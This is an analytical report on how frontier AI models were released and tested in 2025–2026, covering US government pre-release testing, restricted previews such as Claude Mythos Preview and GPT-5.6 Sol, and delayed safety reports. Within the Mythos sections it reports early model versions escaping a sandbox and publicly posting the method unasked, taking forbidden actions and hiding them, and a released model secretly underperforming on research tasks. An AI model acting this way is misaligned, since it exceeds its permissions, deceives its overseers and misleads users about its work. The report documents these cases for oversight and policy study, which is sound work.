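There was no sign by early December 2026 that the framework had been published. By then the administration was working on a separate agreement with the industry, the White House accord of September. Its task force met the signatory companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these steps gives the public access to the framework or the government's test results.

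Congress could replace the arrangement with a law. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The reported changes concern incident reports, audits and state laws, but do not include a government test before release.

### Early warning or licensing in practice

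Supporters of the order see it as a way to get early warning without creating a regulator. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes it in *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* as governing AI through cybersecurity and national security policy instead of a new regulatory regime. The Congressional Research Service also sees a benefit in giving agencies time to look for dangerous uses before the public can use a model. The NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no AI company does, so its testers may recognise a threat that a developer would miss.

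Critics reply that developers cannot realistically refuse. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, bases this argument mainly on two events in June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew them from public use. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

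People with very different politics doubted that the framework was voluntary in practice. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation predicted when Trump signed the order that it would amount to involuntary licensing, and considered the prediction confirmed by the end of June (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) cites the GPT-5.6 case as evidence that the pressure on Anthropic was not isolated. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* makes the milder claim that taking part may be close to mandatory, because companies that stay out risk their reputations and closer national security scrutiny.

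These two events show that the government can keep a model from the public, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist until the end of July. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and it could have done so without the order. OpenAI agreed to a request, which carried more weight because Anthropic had just lost its two best models. The administration cleared OpenAI's broad launch 12 days after the preview began.

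The framework is therefore voluntary if a developer can decline to take part and still release a covered model without suffering for it. Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has done this, because the government has not disclosed who takes part.

A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the approvals were an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," as PYMNTS reported. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues instead that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors.

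### Who chooses the partners

A bank that gets access to a covered model a month before its competitors can find and fix its own flaws sooner, and a security company with early access can build products around the model. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners beyond its aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

The government may know better than a developer which water systems or hospitals are most exposed, which is a good reason to involve it. But officials could also reward allies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the arrangement could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk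 after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but withhold it from its Democratic counterpart. No evidence of such favouritism has emerged, but the partner list is secret, so outsiders would have little chance of finding any.

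It is uncertain how much the government already influences who gets a model first. Stratfor wrote that federal officials vetted the first users of GPT-5.6, and PYMNTS wrote that the administration approved them. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the participants were, which leaves open whether officials could remove anyone.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Under the order, only cyber capability can make a model "covered". A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would fall outside the order. So would a model that deceived its developers, unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI can test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but its budget is far smaller than the British institute's. Once the government has a covered model, the order neither limits its tests to cyberattacks nor requires any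 others.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models and their weaknesses also become a target for spies and criminals.

The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish anything. Keeping attack methods secret is justified, but withholding a test's length, its broad subject or the number of models tested is harder to justify.

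### The effect on British testing

The order does not mention foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it remains unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with them. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

In September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official who described this as the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

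Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time it had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but did not publicly attribute this to the government's request. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

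On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presented this as a reversal by Washington. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was cautious about how long the access would last because Britain relies on another country's technology.

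A rule that American agencies test first could shorten British testing even if the institute eventually got every model. Suppose a developer has a finished model 30 days before its planned release, and the American agencies use the first 20. The institute then has at most 10 days unless the developer delays the release. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time.

### What a government test tells a later user

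If a developer says that the US government tested its model, customers can conclude that officials had a chance to find certain dangers before release, but not that the model passed, because neither arrangement has a published pass mark. A model that the NSA has not designated may have scored below the threshold, or its developer may never have asked.

The government may also have tested something different from the product, such as an earlier checkpoint or a version without safeguards. A test of hacking ability is almost no use to a hospital that wants to know whether a model gives wrong doses or whether an agent will delete the hospital's files.

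A useful statement about government testing in a system card would name the agency, the dates, the checkpoint, the safeguards in place and the subjects of the tests, and summarise what the testers found. A developer can provide most of this without revealing how to carry out an attack. If it reports only that it "worked with the government", customers should give the claim little weight.

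## Restricted previews for selected users

A developer that restricts a preview has to decide who may use the model, what they may do with it, and how closely to watch them. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a dangerous model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic was choosing its first users two months before the June 2026 order offered the government a role in such choices. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September, for partly different reasons.

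### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. Training had suggested that it would be unusually powerful, so for the first time the company kept a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while specialists checked whether it might do damage there. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and let staff use it.

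Over the following weeks, the company's security researchers tested the model on real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Engineers with no security training asked the model to work overnight on a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a working exploit by morning.

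An exploit is code that turns a flaw into an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for the restriction. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those two flaws.

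On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, and the company still rated catastrophic risks as low under that policy. Anthropic restricted the model in a separate decision about cyberattacks, so the policy also set no condition for lifting the restriction.

Anthropic published a 244-page system card the same day, its first for a model it was not making generally available. Anthropic applied the same standard to the model's alignment assessment as it does for a full public release. METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the model before the release, and Anthropic also gave it to government bodies for testing.

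The card describes several incidents with earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Other early versions took forbidden actions and tried to conceal them. Anthropic changed the training several times and saw no equally severe behaviour in the final version.

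A few external pilot users also used earlier versions of the model before the safety report came out, although California's exception for development and evaluation may well cover their use.

### How access to Mythos grew

Anthropic offered the preview through a programme whose terms allowed only defensive cybersecurity use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides the company: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

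On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had to meet its security requirements, and a successful attack on their code had to be potentially catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria favour suppliers whose code many others use, so one partner's repairs can protect organisations that never use the model. But Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

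In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would require safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it only to trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing.

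The post and the release are compatible if Fable 5's safeguards block more than the precise ones Anthropic had in mind, because blocking most advanced security work is easier than telling a defender's request from an attacker's. But Anthropic's posts in May and June did not say how well the safeguards had to perform, so outsiders could not check whether the company had met its own condition.

Export controls interrupted access to both models within days, and Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. By November it was offering a successor, which security teams and life scientists could apply for through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

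### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Sol was the most capable of the three models in the series. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such government-controlled access as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and ordinary customers.

A restricted preview does not always mean that the developer would have kept the model from the public. OpenAI, for example, had concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete one on its own. OpenAI cited uncertainty about these tests as a reason for a phased release.

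GPT-6 Astra was different because OpenAI itself had rated it Critical. Selected customers could use it from 3 September, but OpenAI held back its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI announced at launch that it planned to open Astra to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days, so the lasting restriction was on what the model would do for most users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had described a similar practice in June, when OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

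| Model | First outside access | Safety report | Wide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Pilot users before 7 April 2026, Glasswing partners on 7 April | 7 April | Never in this form; Fable 5, a newer model with more safeguards, on 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 26 June | 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Critical rating published on 1 September, with a separate system card | Planned for the days after 3 September, without the strongest cyber functions |

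The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5.

### Safeguards and logs

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used classifiers to detect three categories of request: prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, which almost never have an innocent purpose; high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which sometimes do; and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws, which usually do. The classifiers flagged requests from Glasswing partners but did not block them, so that defenders could do work that looks the same as an attack. For general releases of models with strong cyber skills, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual uses.

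OpenAI kept much stricter safeguards on GPT-5.6. It trained the models to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers checked answers as the models wrote them. In higher-risk cases, the system could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and suspicious activity could lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI warned its partners that these checks would sometimes delay or block legitimate work, and it wanted to learn from the preview how often this happened.

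The two previews could therefore produce different evidence. Glasswing could show what Mythos Preview does for defenders when nothing blocks it, but not how often Fable 5's safeguards would obstruct honest users. The GPT-5.6 preview could help show this for OpenAI's models.

By November, Anthropic's standard terms for Mythos models required it to keep users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some security customers have reason to object because their prompts may describe unfixed flaws in their own software, and a stolen log would help an attacker. Anthropic was preparing a system that would run automated monitoring on data stored by the customer. Until that system was ready, eligible customers with existing zero-retention agreements could keep them. This exception left Anthropic with fewer records to examine if one of those customers' accounts was compromised.

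### How much time defenders gained

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. While testing the model, Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 and could fix them itself because it controls the code. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, had more trouble. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 of them with Mythos Preview. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers by 22 May, and they had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

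It was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosure, so the number was bound to rise. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a later count of 1,596 reported flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 97, or 6%.

The head start was also short. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June, 80 days after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with that model on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while producing about a third as much text. This was OpenAI's own claim about one benchmark, but it suggests that when only one company restricts its model, the head start may last no longer than the time maintainers normally get to fix a flaw.

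A software flaw remains dangerous on machines that have not installed the update that fixes it. Axios reported that a Mythos model wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. As more flaws are found, more fixes are published, and attackers with similar models can study each one. The preview therefore helps organisations that update quickly more than those that take months.

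### Who is missing from a restricted preview

A restricted preview lets developers see how a model behaves in real work, which they struggle to simulate. But Glasswing's partners were mostly professionals who had agreed to use the model only for cybersecurity, so their use gave little evidence of how it would respond to a distressed teenager or a medical question. Anthropic tested the model for some of these situations, but could not confirm the results from its partners' use.

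A small preview can also miss rare failures. Anthropic found that fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool contained clear cases of early model versions covering up what they had done. At that rate, even heavy use by 50 partners might not produce a single case, and someone would still have to notice any that occurred.

Stolen accounts are more dangerous when the classifiers do not block dangerous requests, as is the case with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's security requirements for partners reduce this risk but cannot remove it. Anthropic also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse damage.

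The launch partners included three companies that sell cloud services, two that sell security products and one large bank. They had a good claim to early access because many other people depend on their systems. But they gained a commercial head start over smaller competitors, partly funded by Anthropic's credits. The June expansion reduced this problem by adding sectors such as water, power and healthcare, but it left out most competitors in every sector. A developer could limit the advantage by publishing its selection criteria, letting any qualified organisation apply and requiring partners to share what they learn. Anthropic moved towards open applications during 2026.

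### Were the warnings marketing?

According to The Decoder, some researchers dismissed OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Sceptics suspected exaggeration again in 2026. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful.

At first, outsiders could check little of the evidence. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so it could not responsibly describe them. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of some of their reports and exploits. When they release the documents, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that the team had those documents in April. Tests by outsiders are better evidence, because a hash does not show that a flaw is serious.

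Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support the claim of a real advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

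Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute had given the model access to the network. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished a second simulation that no model had finished before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer checkpoint as the one that Glasswing partners had received on 7 April. If so, the institute's first results understated the capabilities of the model the partners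 were using.

Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe after its launch. Epoch AI explains that some of those comparisons used the earlier checkpoint, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

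The evidence is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools. In May, reports of severe flaws from 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 average, but those organisations were spending much more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws.

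Anthropic's claim about exploits, the main reason for the restriction, has good independent support. The company may well have benefited from the publicity, but that does not make its warning false.

### Whether a preview changed a later release

Anthropic said in April that the findings in its system card would inform later models. It had already decided to block the most dangerous cyber requests in general releases and planned to try the new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. Fable 5 broadly followed that plan, so its safeguards are not evidence that Anthropic learned from its partners. Neither the May update nor the June announcement traces a change in a later model to a problem that a partner found.

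The partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, so Anthropic began shifting its support towards disclosure and repair, and gave qualifying security teams the tools that partners had used.

The best-documented corrections to the model came from use inside Anthropic. The 24-hour check in February missed the most concerning behaviour, partly because it included too few long working sessions. That behaviour appeared only when staff used the model for real work under monitoring, and Anthropic changed the training before the preview began. This supports the idea that real use reveals failures that tests miss, although Anthropic found these failures without outside customers.

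OpenAI planned to use feedback from the GPT-5.6 preview to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays before the wider release. It had only 13 days to do so. It could show that the preview worked by publishing the share of legitimate requests that its safeguards blocked at the start and end.

Soon after Fable 5's public release, users learned that the model deliberately performed worse on some machine-learning research without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that after users protested, Anthropic made the model refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and tell the user in either case. Security teams scanning code for flaws would probably not have noticed the problem, even if their version had included the same restriction.

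## When safety results are published, and what they contain

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. A year earlier, people had used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 22 days before Google published any safety report on it. Google then revised that report several times, and comparing the versions shows how much the first one left out.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

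On 25 March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to users of its developer site, AI Studio, and to subscribers of its Gemini app. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it the company's most advanced model for complex tasks and noted that it had entered LMArena's ranking in first place. A model needs votes to get a rating there, so some members of the public must have tried it before the announcement, which makes the 22 days a minimum.

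The announcement contained no safety results. Google first told Fortune, on 2 April, that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the model an "experimental" release. The second explanation appears in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development.

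Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, when it was offering essentially the model the card describes under the label "preview". Google compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated tests, such as how often each model broke Google's content rules, and found improvements on all five. It gave no results on weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research or deception, but promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon.

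*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called Google's six-page model card "meager". Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. Other experts also found too little in the card to judge the model's risks, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025).

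Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, 34 days after the release, in a 17-page version of the card. TIME reported the card's conclusion that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, but not to a dangerous level. Google also mentioned outside testers for the first time, without naming them.

On 9 May Google updated its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) again to cover a newer version of the model, labelled 05-06. The March version had crossed Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, so the company planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Google ran its automated content-safety tests on the May version too, but it repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests and relied on the March results for the other dangerous capabilities.

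Google's longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), appeared in June and covered the whole model family. The main results on dangerous capabilities had been public for weeks by then.

Bankston's question about whether Google had finished testing before the release is still unanswered. In the May card, Google said its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. When a model stayed below the alert thresholds, Google's policy was to treat that result as evidence about every model it would build before the next regular round of tests. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on Gemini 2.0's results and completed the dangerous-capability tests later.

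The April card suggests otherwise. It lists tests under the Frontier Safety Framework among evaluations that took place "prior to release", but Google dropped those words from the May version and described the framework tests separately. Neither version gives the test dates, so the question remains open. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the critical levels, as Google had expected, but users had the model for about a month before they could learn that it had crossed a warning threshold for cyberattacks.

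### Which promises covered the model

Critics accused Google of breaking public promises, and Google called the accusation "inaccurate". The case against Google differs for each of the three relevant sets of voluntary commitments.

The White House commitments of July 2023 clearly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They covered public releases of models more powerful than the frontier of that time, with no exemption for experimental ones, and Google advertised the model as the leader on common benchmarks. According to Nolan and Kahn, the promised report was to cover societal risks such as bias, dangerous capabilities as far as a company could responsibly disclose them, and the results of other safety tests.

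The April card fell well short of that list. But the commitments set no deadline, so Google could argue that the later versions fulfilled them. The delay still undermined the purpose of the commitments, because a report on a model's limitations is most useful when people start using the model.

Google had also accepted a voluntary code from the G7 countries in October 2023. Under it, companies report a model's capabilities, its limitations, and the areas where its use is appropriate or inappropriate. The April card covered most of this in general terms but included little about inappropriate use.

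The strongest accusations are based on the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which Google promised to assess risks before deployment. PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of this promise because it published nothing for three weeks and then left out any external testing. But the promise concerns when a company assesses risks, and Google could have done so before deployment even though it published late.

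PauseAI has a better case on another Seoul promise, to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. In April, Fortune asked Google directly whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google could dispute that, because the promise refers to how a company assesses its models in general and does not clearly require an answer about each one. Even so, a company that promises to explain the role of governments should be able to answer a reporter's questions about it.

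Google's argument about experimental releases is weak under all three, because none makes an exception for unfinished models. The argument would also let a developer release and withdraw a model without publishing a report of its own for it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released it only as an experimental model.

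### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 a group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, described their open letter, which PauseAI published. They asked the company to:

- define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible;
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release;
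- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the exact testing dates.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. It also told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research and Dreadnode, a security company. Fortune had asked about the institute in April, and the answer became public more than five months after the release.

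The request for testing dates is the most useful of the three, because an evaluator's name does not show whether it had the model before the public did, or for how long. The proposed definition of deployment would have settled the argument about "experimental" releases, but it would not cover a restricted preview such as Mythos Preview. California's later law defines deployment more broadly, so giving one third party access can count as deployment.

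### Other late reports in 2025

Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published late. It released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card 23 days later, on 25 February. Nolan and Kahn cited this as another case of a company's safety reporting failing to keep up with its releases.

xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card, and the card it later published carries the date 20 August, a gap of 42 days. For the previous model, Grok 3, the Future of Life Institute found no card at all when it compared companies' safety reports in July 2025. xAI's announcement of Grok 3 contained no safety evaluations either.

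OpenAI's decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 was different, because the company did not consider the model to be frontier and never promised a report.

### Whether the delays ended

Google has since published cards much sooner after release. Its list gives only the latest date on which it published or updated each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, so a reader who relied on the list alone would overestimate the delay by more than two months. Readers are less likely to underestimate a delay, because if the latest date is the day of release, Google had published a card by the end of that day.

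The safety results for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash are all dated the day the model was released. But the commentator handyai (2026) wrote in *Model Drop*, at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, that Google had published no safety card for the model and had not committed to a date for one.

The two accounts can both be true if the card went online a few hours after the model, or if the commentator missed it. He also complained that Google had not given the model's rating under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy, so he may not have known where to look. Google's date is better evidence than a post written within hours of the release, although it does not show whether the card or the model came first that day.

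The table counts from the first announced access. Selected testers or visitors to a comparison site may have used a model earlier.

| Model | First announced access | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | 16 April 2025 | 22 days (34 for dangerous-capability results) |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
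| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, as a preview | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, restricted | 7 April 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026, generally available | 19 May 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026, restricted | 26 June 2026 | None |

These few prominent models do not show what every developer does, but Google's practice has clearly changed, for previews as well as finished products. The cause is harder to establish, because Gemini 3 Pro came not only after the parliamentarians' letter but also after the EU's duties for new models began and after California signed SB 53, which made a report at deployment compulsory from January 2026.

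Google had also shown more caution soon after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2025 it announced Deep Think, a mode that lets the model consider several hypotheses before it answers. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5*, the company was taking extra time for frontier safety evaluations and advice from safety experts because the mode was pushing the frontier. Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro in similar terms in March but announced no such pause.

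### What makes a report informative

A report published on time can still leave out most of what readers need. Meta published a card for Llama 4 within days of releasing the model, but the Future of Life Institute found that its account of dangerous capabilities had minimal detail and no quantitative results. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, but its May version was much more informative.

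A good report identifies the checkpoint behind each result, as Google's May card does. Its table of dangerous capabilities has separate columns for the March and May versions, and the May column has "N/A" for biological and other weapons, AI research and deception. This shows that, of these dangers, Google tested the May version only for cyberattacks and inferred the rest. A single combined list of results would have hidden these gaps.

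The number of tasks is just as important. On Google's broader cybersecurity test, the March version solved 21 of 48 challenges and the May version solved 22. Google concluded that the two performed about equally well, and readers can check that against the scores. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an increase in cyber capabilities over Gemini 3 Pro without giving any scores, so readers can't tell whether the model solved one more challenge or ten. The later card was published far more promptly, but it is less useful on this subject.

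Comparisons with an older model have a similar weakness if the report doesn't give the older model's results. In its April 2025 model card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's text content rules at a rate 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. In the May card, it put the improvement for the same version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 7.0 points because it had changed the tests. On images, the improvement shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. Google warned readers not to compare the figures across cards. Neither card gave the rate itself, so readers could not tell whether the model broke the rules in 1% of the tests or 20%.

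Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was below that of a good human solution, but its best attempts sometimes matched or beat the human score. Someone who can run the model many times will keep the best attempt, so a report should give the best result and the number of tries as well as the average. It should also say which mode was tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google focused on Deep Think mode but ran the cyberattack tests both with and without it. Google found that the model performed considerably worse with Deep Think after accounting for the cost of the extra computing.

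Faulty tests can hide a capability too. In an appendix to the May card, Google described checking samples of the model's attempts for technical errors and cheating. For cybersecurity, it checked at least one attempt from each test environment, choosing a successful one where possible. This is a light check, but describing it lets readers decide how much to trust the scores.

A safety score means little without the threshold it should stay under. A model would reach Google's critical level for cyber help if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024. The May card includes this definition and reports that the model had passed the earlier alert threshold. It gives the model's scores but not the score that would count as reaching either level, so readers cannot judge how close the model was to the critical level.

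Results from outside evaluators help most where the developer did not run its own tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's own experts asked open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not about chemical ones. Google said its outside testers covered chemistry, but its section on weapons reported only internal results. Readers therefore had multiple-choice scores for chemistry but no results on harder, open-ended questions.

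Finally, a report should explain why the developer decided to release the model. The May card says that an internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, approved the release, but it doesn't explain why. A useful explanation would include the main uncertainty, the safeguards the decision depended on, and what result would have stopped the release. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the evidence justified the approval.

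### When one report relies on another

Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) contains only a short passage on dangerous capabilities. Google had found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it considered its most generally capable model, was below every critical level. It saw no meaningful new abilities or material improvement in the relevant areas in Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it concluded that this model was also unlikely to reach a critical level.

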